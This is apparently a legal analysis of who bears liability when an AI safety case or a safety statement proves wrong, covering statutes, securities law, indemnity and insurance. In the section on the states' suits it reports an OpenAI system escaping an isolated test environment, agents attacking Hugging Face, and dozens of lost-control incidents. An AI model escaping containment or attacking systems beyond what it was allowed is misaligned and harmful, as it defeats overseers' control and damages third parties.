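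SB 53 exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the company in the invented example, where a setting had switched off the filters for contractors, repeats on its website that the filters run on every route. The company owes nothing if the signer saw tests of every route and could not reasonably have found the flaw in those tests. If the signer never asked about the contractors, the exemption does not apply, because the statement was honest but not reasonable. The penalty may still be smaller than for a lie, because it depends on the severity of the violation.

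The good-faith exception is harder to apply when the signer was careful but someone else in the company knew the truth. SB 53 doesn't specify whose good faith counts. California's Civil Code generally treats an employer as knowing what its employees know and should have passed on, so the company could lose its defence if an engineer had seen the filter logs and kept quiet.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so a prosecutor could compare the two versions. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic expressed less doubt than in the private version about whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. A literally accurate statement can mislead if it leaves out doubts the company has recorded elsewhere. Anthropic could answer that METR, which read the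 private version, agreed that the overall risk was low.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large developer. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators amended the bill to cut the maximum from $10 million and add the good-faith exception. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the Act sets no penalty for them if they break it.

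The exception does not cover breaches of the framework itself. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and must then follow that process. If a framework requires two executives to approve each release and one signs alone because the other is travelling, the company has broken the law even if the model is harmless. The maximum penalty is again $1 million. This gives companies a reason to promise little in the framework they publish to comply with the law. Anthropic's compliance framework for the California law is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

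These penalties apply only to the developer, so the signer faces none of them. The Act protects safety staff who report certain dangers, but does not make them liable for what the company publishes.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York will have nearly the same rules from 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so a California company that offers its models to New Yorkers must comply.

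According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York prohibits all frontier developers from making false or misleading statements. Large developers also must not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Davis Polk notes that New York, like California, makes an exception for statements that are both honest and reasonable.

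Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The state's attorney general can sue large developers under the Act, but private citizens cannot, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A careless statement on a company's website could break both states' laws, and a later violation in New York would then carry the higher maximum.

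### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, Article 101 of its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million for conduct that California could fine at most $1 million per violation.

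The provision on statements is narrower than the American bans. It covers only incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a provider supplies in response to a formal request from the Commission, so it would not cover a misleading blog post. But the Commission can also fine a provider for breaching its main duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a poor safety case could be evidence of such a breach.

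The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider whose signer took proper care should therefore avoid a fine for a wrong answer, as it would in California. The Commission probably would not need to identify the careless employee. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a data protection fine against Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company that had kept tenants' data for too long. It held that a regulator must show intent or negligence, but need not attribute the breach to a named person or show that management knew of it. If the court applied the same reasoning to AI, a company could not avoid a fine by leaving it unclear who had approved a document. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to assign responsibility for risk internally, but the fine falls on the provider.

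### Section 11 and the people who sign

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business and its risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if, when the statement took effect, it contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to stop it from being misleading. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983) that the company's liability is "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

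Investors can also sue everyone who signed the registration statement, any directors who did not sign, and the banks that underwrote the sale. The chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the board must all sign. These defendants have a "due diligence" defence, which for most of the document requires them to prove that they investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the statements were true. In a negligence claim, the investor would instead have to prove that the defendant was careless.

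*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows how demanding that can be. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, went bankrupt the year after it sold bonds to the public using a registration statement with serious errors. Two of its founders had little formal education and may not have read it, but the judge held that this made no difference. Another director, a banker named Auslander, had joined the board about a month before the sale. He had checked the company's reputation and accepted its officers' assurances, but the judge found him liable for most of the errors because he had verified nothing himself.

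Auslander did escape liability for the figures that outside auditors had certified. A signer may rely on a part of the document prepared by a named expert unless there is reason to doubt it. The expert becomes liable for that part, but must have consented to being named. Section 11 defines experts as accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else whose profession gives authority to what they say. Whether AI safety work is a profession therefore matters here too. If it is, an evaluator who consented to certify a company's safety claims would protect the directors but take on liability to investors.

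Investors can recover the fall in the value of their shares, measured from the price they paid, up to the offering price. Someone who paid $100 in the offering and sold at $70 could claim $30, less any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. Investors usually do not need to have read the registration statement, but they must show that it covered their shares. A person injured by the model has no claim under section 11.

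English law is similar for honest mistakes in a prospectus. The people responsible for it, including the directors, have a defence if they show that they made reasonable enquiries and reasonably believed the statement. Since January 2026 they have had more protection for statements about the future that the prospectus labels as such. An investor suing over one of these must show that the person responsible knew it was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was.

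### A hypothetical claim over Anthropic's filing

In November 2026, Anthropic's amended registration statement for its initial public offering included a safety judgement that the company had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

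Suppose this wording remains in the final version and investors buy shares. A year later, the company announces that its models had already met the threshold when the statement took effect, and that it will have to delay products to add protections. The share price falls by a third.

The signers would first argue that they had given an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The court's example was a company that said it believed it was obeying the law without having consulted a lawyer. A company that gave an opinion on its models without consulting its safety staff would be similar. Omitting one evaluator's disagreement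 would be less serious, since investors know that companies weigh conflicting evidence. The investors would also struggle to show that METR's disagreement was hidden from them if METR had published it.

If the court found the statement misleading anyway, each signer would need to prove that they had made a reasonable investigation. A director who read the risk report and the internal criticism that came with it, and questioned the authors, would have a good defence. A director who received the criticism but did not read it would have a weaker defence than one who was never sent it, because the warning was in their files. The law that protects many forecasts by listed companies would not apply, because it excludes initial public offerings.

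Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both approve its risk reports. The chief executive must also sign the registration statement, and is therefore exposed to liability under section 11. The Responsible Scaling Officer is liable under that section only if they also sign the statement, sit on the board or are named in it as an expert. A director who trusted a flawed analysis could therefore be liable under section 11 when the person who wrote it is not.

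Once a company has public shareholders, a safety error can also cause financial loss without injuring anyone. If the company denied in its registration statement that it had a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor filters, and its share price fell when the gap became public, investors might have a claim even if nobody had misused the model.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's system had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, as Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also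 alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta did not sue any executive or member of the safety staff, although the law he used, California's Unfair Competition Law, applies to individuals as well as companies. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), an appeal court upheld penalties against a man who ran his company's misleading scheme to sell discount coupons. To be liable, an individual must have taken part in the practice or controlled it, so a chief executive who approved a deceptive safety claim would be at more risk than an analyst whose work the claim misrepresented.

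This older law is in one way harsher on honest errors than SB 53. A company can break it by making a statement that is likely to deceive the public, even if the company was careful and didn't intend to deceive anyone. SB 53's good-faith exception looks like a weak defense for OpenAI here, because it exempts statements only from SB 53's own ban. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), another law blocks a claim under the Unfair Competition Law only if it makes the conduct lawful, not if it merely declines to make it unlawful.

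Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits. That amount is far below SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total for both defendants would be about $265,000. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, counting each misleading communication as a separate violation.

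Bonta's other claim, public nuisance, concerns OpenAI's conduct more than its statements. It may also require the state to prove more about what OpenAI knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the state had to prove that paint companies actually knew of the danger when they promoted lead paint for use inside homes. OpenAI's records of earlier escapes would be important evidence of whether it knew of the danger.

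Eight other states had sued OpenAI on 14 October. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each used their own courts and consumer protection laws, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, which they say can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want courts to restrict work on self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that the AI shares human values. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

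Xinhua identifies no defendant in these eight suits other than OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits. The families of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams named Sam Altman personally in two of the private suits. A state may see less reason to name an individual, since it mainly wants the company to change its practices and pay penalties that few individuals could afford.

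The states' cases are at an early stage and their allegations are unproven, but the sums could be large. The eight states sued OpenAI after Meta agreed to settle claims over children's safety on its social networks. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts that settlement at $18 billion, and *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) puts it at $16.7 billion. Either figure is thousands of times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

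| Law | Who is liable | Which statements | State of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's framework | Honest and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
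| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Wrong, incomplete or misleading answers to Commission requests | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Companies, and individuals who took part | Business statements likely to deceive the public | None required | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution |
| Section 11 | The company, signers, directors, underwriters and named experts | Untrue or misleading registration statements | None for the company; others must prove reasonable care | Investors' losses, up to the offering price |

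### Proposals in the Senate

In September 2026 senators discussed two sets of rules that would govern safety work itself, not only statements about it. The first would create a federal duty of care. Under it, the commerce secretary could require AI developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A safety case would be the obvious proof to submit, and its signer would in effect be vouching for the company to the government. The plan would also give federal courts a role, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026).

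The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), which could end California's and New York's rules on statements about AI risk. *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a Reuters report that the bill had little chance of becoming law even if Congress passed it, because President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

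The second proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would expose operators and developers of AI agents to criminal charges as well as civil claims, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want it to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.

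The words "should have known" matter most to an honest signer, because they could make a careless approval part of a crime. Murphy said that executives might go to jail if their products caused harm. Whether an employee who approved the safeguards would count as a "developer" depends on the bill's definitions. It was also unclear in early October whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported a day later only that they had announced plans to.

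Under the current hacking law, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or intended that the access was unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not bring such a charge over the agents' break-ins as the law stands. No one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anybody. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if the reports on the incident said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment complete with a confession.

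Ohm asked Congress to make developers strictly liable when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious injury, so that liability would not depend on who knew what. He also thought existing state tort law could adapt, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that even the current hacking law might apply to later incidents, because only the first company to suffer a breakout could say it did not know its agents could behave that way. Courts have yet to accept that argument, and a company can know that agents are able to break out without knowing that a particular one will. If courts did accept it, every incident report a developer published would make it harder for the next signer to claim ignorance.

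## Who pays when a signer is found negligent

When a court finds a signer negligent, the employer usually pays. Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people harmed by wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them properly. Approving safety cases is a signer's job, so a developer could hardly argue that a careless approval fell outside it. The claimant must prove that an employee was careless, but doesn't have to sue that employee.

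Claimants usually sue only the employer because it "will have the funds to pay", as a British government committee wrote in *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (Ministry of Labour and National Service, 1959). An employer can be liable even when the employee acted dishonestly. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing away her property, and the House of Lords held the firm liable although it had gained nothing.

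Employers are normally vicariously liable for employees but not for independent contractors. Choi warns that AI companies could avoid responsibility by outsourcing work such as compiling and cleaning data. An outside consultant who approved part of a safety case might have no employer to help pay damages, and would also lack the protection California gives employees.

### Reimbursement in California

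Under section 2802 of the California Labor Code (2026), an employer must indemnify an employee for "all necessary expenditures or losses" that result directly from doing the job. If a signer has to pay a victim, the signer can therefore demand the money back from the company. Another section of the Code prevents employees from waiving this right.

Section 2802 has no exception for carelessness, but it does exclude an employee who obeyed an instruction they believed was unlawful. Suppose a developer's published framework requires two executives to approve each release, and the chief executive tells one of them to approve a model alone. This would break SB 53, but the executive who obeyed would lose the right to reimbursement for the consequences only if they believed the instruction was unlawful.

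According to the law firm Littler, a California appeal court explained in *Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen* (2011) that the right generally covers the cost of defending a lawsuit brought by an outsider. But the costs must be necessary. California Attorney's Fees' *Former Employee's Insistence On Own Counsel In Lawsuit* describes an employee who insisted on choosing a lawyer when the employer's insurer was willing to provide one. The employee asked for $807,421 and recovered $1,908. A signer who distrusts the company's lawyers, perhaps because the company wants to blame the signer, should settle who will pay for a separate lawyer before hiring one.

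English employees have no equivalent statutory right. A company may agree to indemnify its directors against most claims by outsiders, but a signer who is not a director depends largely on the employment contract and the employer's goodwill.

### Delaware's limits on indemnity

Section 145 of the Delaware Code's *Title 8 Corporations* (2026) mostly permits companies to indemnify their people rather than requiring it. When an outsider sues, the company may pay the signer's legal costs, settlement or judgment if the signer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. Losing the case doesn't by itself show that the signer failed this test.

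The test concerns the company's interests, so a signer who carelessly accepted a weak safety case could still have reasonably believed that the launch would be good for the company. A signer who never opened the document would have more trouble showing that this belief was reasonable. If the signer is a director or officer when the company decides whether to pay, the decision belongs to the shareholders, independent lawyers or directors who are not parties to the lawsuit. This prevents a chief executive who signed off on a model from approving their own indemnity.

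Only directors and certain officers have a right under section 145 to recover their legal costs when they win. For this purpose, Delaware counts as officers only people in posts such as chief executive and chief financial officer, the highest-paid executives named in a listed company's filings, and anyone who has agreed in writing to be treated as an officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would not qualify by title alone. Companies can promise more in their bylaws or in contracts, and a signer outside California should check whether the employer has.

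The table applies these rules to the five degrees of fault, for a signer who works in California for a Delaware company and faces a claim by an injured outsider.

| Degree of fault | Is the employer liable to the victim? | Section 2802 | Section 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without negligence | No | Must cover necessary defence costs | May cover defence costs, and must if a director or qualifying officer wins |
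| Negligence | Yes | Must reimburse the signer | May reimburse the signer |
| Gross negligence | Yes | Probably must, since the text does not exclude it | Doubtful if the signer had no reasonable basis for approving |
| Recklessness | Yes | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Fraud | Usually, if committed in the course of the job | Almost certainly no duty to pay | No |

The victim can therefore still claim against the company when the signer loses protection. After a fraudulent approval, the company may have to pay the victim in full and owe the signer nothing.

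### When the employer sues the signer

An employer that has paid for an employee's mistake may try to recover the money from the employee. In 1949 Lister, a lorry driver, reversed in a yard and injured his father, who worked with him. The father won £1,600 from their employer, the Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company. Its insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without asking the company. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1956), the House of Lords made the son repay everything. All five judges agreed that an employee owes the employer a contractual duty to take care. They refused, by three to two, to read into the son's contract a promise that the company would protect him through insurance.

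The decision alarmed employers and trade unions, and the government appointed the 1959 committee to study it. The committee found few cases in which employees had to pay. In one, a court ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken more than nine years. Employers generally accepted ordinary carelessness as a cost of business and dismissed staff for anything worse.

In 1953, many insurers made a "gentleman's agreement" not to sue a careless employee over an injury to a fellow worker unless the employer consented, except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. The Ministry of Labour and National Service report notes that the agreement applied only to employers' liability policies, which cover injuries to staff. Such an agreement would not protect a signer whose approval led to the death of a customer or a stranger.

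The Court of Appeal later weakened the insurers' position. In *Morris v Ford Motor Co* (1973), a cleaning firm that had agreed to cover Ford's losses tried to recover them from a careless Ford employee, and the court refused by two to one. But *Lister* is still good law, according to LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice*, updated in March 2026.

An English signer would have a better defence against an employer's claim for reimbursement if the employer was also at fault. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a patient died after an inexperienced doctor gave him an anaesthetic. The hospital board wanted the doctor to pay the whole cost of the widow's claim, but the Court of Appeal left the board with most of it because it had not supervised the doctor properly. A developer that gave its signer one afternoon to read a long safety case could also expect to bear most of the cost.

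California law is less clear. Section 2865 of the Labor Code makes an employee who is guilty of "a culpable degree of negligence" liable to the employer for the resulting damage. If that meant ordinary negligence, a signer could claim reimbursement under section 2802 and then owe the same money back under section 2865. The two sections fit together better if "culpable" means something worse than an ordinary mistake. A case described by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore offers some support for this reading. An appeal court let a shop worker pursue a section 2802 claim alleging that the employer had treated routine mistakes as theft and intimidated staff into signing promises to repay its losses. But the state's Supreme Court said in *Continental Casualty v. Phoenix Construction* (1956) that an employer who has paid for an employee's unauthorised negligence may recover from that employee.

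A developer also has practical reasons not to sue the signer. It would have to prove in public that its own approval was careless, perhaps while victims were still suing it, and its remaining safety staff might refuse to sign anything.

### Shareholders and ignored warnings

Shareholders can sometimes sue a director or officer on the company's behalf. Any damages from such a suit, called a derivative suit, go to the company. A *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case about directors, is a derivative suit that accuses the defendant of failing to oversee the business. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers also owe a duty of oversight.

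The defendant, David Fairhurst, had run human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including formal complaints to a federal agency and a walkout by workers in more than thirty cities. He had also harassed employees. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster allowed the claim to proceed. He wrote that officers must deal with warnings in their area of responsibility or report them to someone more senior, and must make a good-faith effort to obtain such information.

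But Laster also held that officers are liable for failures of oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a warning. This protects the first three signers on the ladder of fault, who all believed the safety case was sound. The reckless signer, who ignored an engineer's warning, would be much more likely to be held liable. Safety is that signer's own area, so they could not argue that the warning was someone else's responsibility.

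The court dismissed even the McDonald's suit five weeks later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether the company should sue. In December 2023, in *Segway v. Cai*, another judge corrected what she called the "misimpression" that these claims are easier to bring against officers than against directors, as Sidley's *Bad Things Can Happen to Corporations* (2024) explains.

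In August 2026, the court took the same approach to a safety failure at Boeing. Shareholders had sued the company's directors and officers after a door plug blew out of an aircraft over Portland, Oregon, because workers had not replaced its bolts. According to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, the complaint included 95 pages on routine reports to the board, which the shareholders presented as ignored warnings. The judge saw the reports as evidence that the board was doing its job. On that reasoning, Anthropic's directors would not breach their duty of loyalty merely by receiving internal criticism of each risk report. But the court distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh, from clear legal obligations, which they may not disobey. Directors would therefore take a greater legal risk by ignoring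 a warning that a release would break SB 53 than by ignoring a warning that a test was weak.

The bad-faith rule covers failures of oversight, but approving a model is also a decision, so the rule may not cover every claim over a sign-off. Delaware lets a company excuse its officers from paying damages for carelessness when shareholders sue directly, but not when the claim belongs to the company. Laster thought this limit might preserve claims against officers for grossly negligent decisions. Gross negligence in Delaware company law still means conduct close to recklessness, so an officer who makes an ordinary honest mistake should be safe from this claim too.

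### A $50 million judgment

Suppose someone misuses a developer's model and kills a person, and a California court orders the developer and its signer to pay the victim's family $50 million. The signer was negligent but honest, and the developer is vicariously liable. Each owes the full amount, but the family can collect it only once. The signer has $3 million that creditors can reach. For simplicity, nobody has insurance and the court blames no one else. If the court also blamed the person who misused the model, California would limit what the signer owes for losses such as companionship.

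If the company is solvent, it pays the $50 million and the signer pays nothing. If the family collects $3 million from the signer first, the company pays the other $47 million and must reimburse the signer for the $3 million under section 2802.

Now suppose the company is bankrupt and can pay its ordinary creditors only 20 cents on the dollar. The family receives $10 million from it and pursues the signer for the other $40 million. A company's bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company but not against its employees, although courts sometimes extend the protection to them.

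| | Solvent company | Insolvent company |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays the family | $50 million | $10 million |
| Signer pays the family | $0 | $3 million |
| Family never receives | $0 | $37 million |

The signer still has a right to reimbursement, but under federal bankruptcy law the family must be paid in full first. The signer will therefore almost certainly not recover the $3 million. John Babb, the surveyor in *Merrett v Babb*, was likewise personally exposed because his firm had failed.

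The signer could also file for bankruptcy, which would normally cancel the rest of the debt. In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), the US Supreme Court let an uninsured doctor cancel a malpractice judgment of about $355,000 this way, because the doctor had not intended to injure the patient. A signer who had committed fraud could not rely on that decision.

If the developer becomes insolvent, the signer can face a second claim. After the drug company Teligent went bankrupt, an administrator took over its legal claims and sued its former directors and officers for failing to oversee compliance with drug safety rules. Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, reports that the court let the claims against the chief executive and chief scientific officer proceed but dismissed the one against the chief financial officer, whose job did not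 include drug safety. An administrator collecting money for creditors has less reason than the old management to spare a former officer. Section 145 also does not permit a company to pay a judgment that an officer owes to the company itself.

A large developer could easily pay a $50 million judgment. But a thousand such judgments would total $50 billion, and a safety case is often meant to rule out disasters on that scale. The employer's promise to pay is therefore least reliable after the kind of failure the signer was employed to prevent. Much of the signer's wealth may also be in company shares, which would lose most of their value at the same time.

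### Personal exposure and deterrence

An honest signer employed in California by a solvent developer is very unlikely to pay damages personally, even after a negligent approval. The signer may still spend months dealing with the lawsuit and could lose their job. The risk of paying personally is greater for contractors, for employees outside California whose contracts promise no indemnity, and for anyone whose employer becomes insolvent.

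This protection could make signers less careful. The 1959 committee opposed abolishing employees' liability to the people they injure, partly because it thought workplace safety depended on staff facing the consequences of carelessness. It also questioned whether the law should protect professionals and executives who could afford their own insurance. Choi similarly thinks that rules aimed at AI technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause.

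Laster's opinion in the McDonald's case lists reasons for protecting officers: judges assess business decisions poorly and with hindsight, one person can face a loss far out of proportion to their role, and capable people may refuse the job. The last two apply especially to a salaried safety specialist, who might reject safe models rather than risk losing everything. The threat also doesn't grow with the size of the disaster, because someone with $3 million can lose no more than that whether the judgment is for $50 million or $50 billion.

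If the company pays, it has a reason to choose careful signers and give them enough time, and it can dismiss those who do poor work or cut their pay. This probably deters negligence better than a judgment the signer cannot pay, but it works less well when the signer is the chief executive. Only the board can discipline a chief executive, who also gains far more from a launch than a specialist does. There is therefore a stronger case for making chief executives bear part of the loss themselves, for instance by requiring them to return bonuses after a negligent approval.

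The rules on bad faith create a different problem, because an officer who ignores a warning risks a shareholder claim but one who never asks a difficult question is usually safe. Laster's opinion partly closes this gap by treating an officer who deliberately avoids setting up a way to receive warnings as acting in bad faith too. It does not cover a signer who has a working reporting system but lacks the curiosity to ask questions.

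## How liability insurance treats error and fraud

An employer's promise to cover a signer's losses is worth little if the employer becomes insolvent, so the signer may depend on insurance. Liability insurance generally pays for honest mistakes, including negligent ones, but a fraud exclusion removes cover for dishonest or deliberately wrongful acts. This exclusion poses little risk to an honest signer. The bigger risks are that someone told the insurer about the problem too late, that the company gave wrong answers when it applied for the policy, or that the policy excludes AI altogether.

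### The policies that might pay

In the invented example, a signer carelessly approves a safety case for a filtered model, and a contractor with unfiltered access uses it to make a toxin that kills people. The families' claims would normally fall under the developer's general liability policy, which covers accidental injury and property damage. The signer's mistake can still be an accident even though the contractor meant to kill. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that a building company's careless hiring of a man who later abused a schoolgirl could be an accident for insurance purposes, although the abuse was deliberate.

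Most American insurers base general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO) and amend them with endorsements. One long-standing ISO endorsement excludes injury caused by a faulty test or evaluation, or by reliance on it. A developer with that endorsement would probably have no cover under its general liability policy for a wrong sign-off.

Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions (E&O), covers claims that a company did skilled work badly. It usually pays customers who have lost money, such as a bank that relied on an assurance about a model, and often excludes physical injury. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology E&O policies could cover AI failures as software failures, even though the policies did not mention AI.

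Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers claims about how people ran the company, including shareholders' claims over a misleading registration statement. It too usually excludes physical injury, so it would not pay the families. It mainly helps an executive by paying losses the company cannot or is not allowed to reimburse, for example because the company is bankrupt.

D&O and E&O policies are normally claims-made, so they cover a claim only if they are in force when it arrives, not when the signer made the mistake. John Babb, the surveyor in *Merrett v Babb*, had no cover because his firm's policy had ended before the buyer claimed. A departing signer therefore has reason to ask whether the company must keep buying cover for its former staff, and whether it will buy "run-off" cover for later claims if it closes. Standard general liability policies instead cover injuries that happen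 during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later.

### Whether a safety reviewer has cover

A safety reviewer below officer rank is usually insured under general liability and E&O policies, but has little protection from D&O insurance. For example, the food company Dole's D&O policy, which was the subject of *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021) in the Delaware Supreme Court, insured people "duly elected or appointed" as directors, officers, trustees or managers. It insured other employees only if they were defendants in a securities claim.

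Under that wording, the policy would cover a reviewer if investors sued over a false statement in a share offering, but not if a state sued the reviewer for taking part in a deceptive safety claim to consumers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might have to prove that the company had formally appointed them as an officer, since the word "officer" in a job title may not be enough. A company can avoid that dispute by having the insurer list the position in the policy.

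The table shows the usual position, using Dole's wording for D&O. Individual policies differ.

| Person | General liability | Professional indemnity (E&O) | D&O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, for work as an officer | Usually | Yes |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Usually | Yes, if formally appointed as an officer |
| Safety reviewer below officer rank | Yes, for work within the job | Usually | Only in securities claims |
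| Outside consultant | Usually not | Only if the policy includes contractors | No |

The standard general liability form does not cover employees for injuries they cause to colleagues. If the toxin killed one of the developer's own staff, that policy might not cover the reviewer.

### The wording of a fraud exclusion

Dole's exclusion removed cover for gains the insured was not legally entitled to, for "any willful violation of any statute or regulation", and for "any deliberately criminal or fraudulent act, error or omission". Each part applied only after a "final and non-appealable adjudication" against the same insured person "in the underlying action", meaning the lawsuit for which that person wanted cover.

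The exclusion's reference to statutes could apply to a signer who honestly believed the model was safe. If the company's published framework required two signatures and an executive knowingly signed alone, the company would be in breach of SB 53, and its insurer could call the violation wilful. The executive would probably keep their own cover, because the state can sue only the company under SB 53 and the exclusion requires a judgment against the person losing cover.

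If a policy excludes only "deliberately" fraudulent acts, a reckless signer may still be covered. A reckless statement can count as fraud, but a signer who ignored a warning and then assured a customer that the filters worked could argue that the fraud was not deliberate. Delaware courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguities against the insurer.

The requirement of a final judgment gives the most protection. In 2013 David Murdock, Dole's chief executive and owner of about 40% of its stock, bought the rest for $13.50 a share. Other shareholders sued. After a trial, a judge found that Murdock and Dole's president, Michael Carter, had committed fraud and lowered the price of the deal by 16.9%, and held them liable for about $148 million. Murdock settled for the full amount before the court entered a final judgment. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the deal brought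 a second suit based on the same findings, and Dole settled it for $74 million.

RSUI, which had sold Dole $10 million of cover above $75 million from other insurers, refused to contribute. The Delaware Supreme Court required it to pay the full $10 million plus interest. The fraud exclusion did not apply to the settlement of the second suit, because no court had decided in that suit whether anyone committed fraud. That settlement alone was large enough to use up RSUI's cover, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the judge's findings in the first suit counted as final. The trial court in the insurance case had held that they did not.

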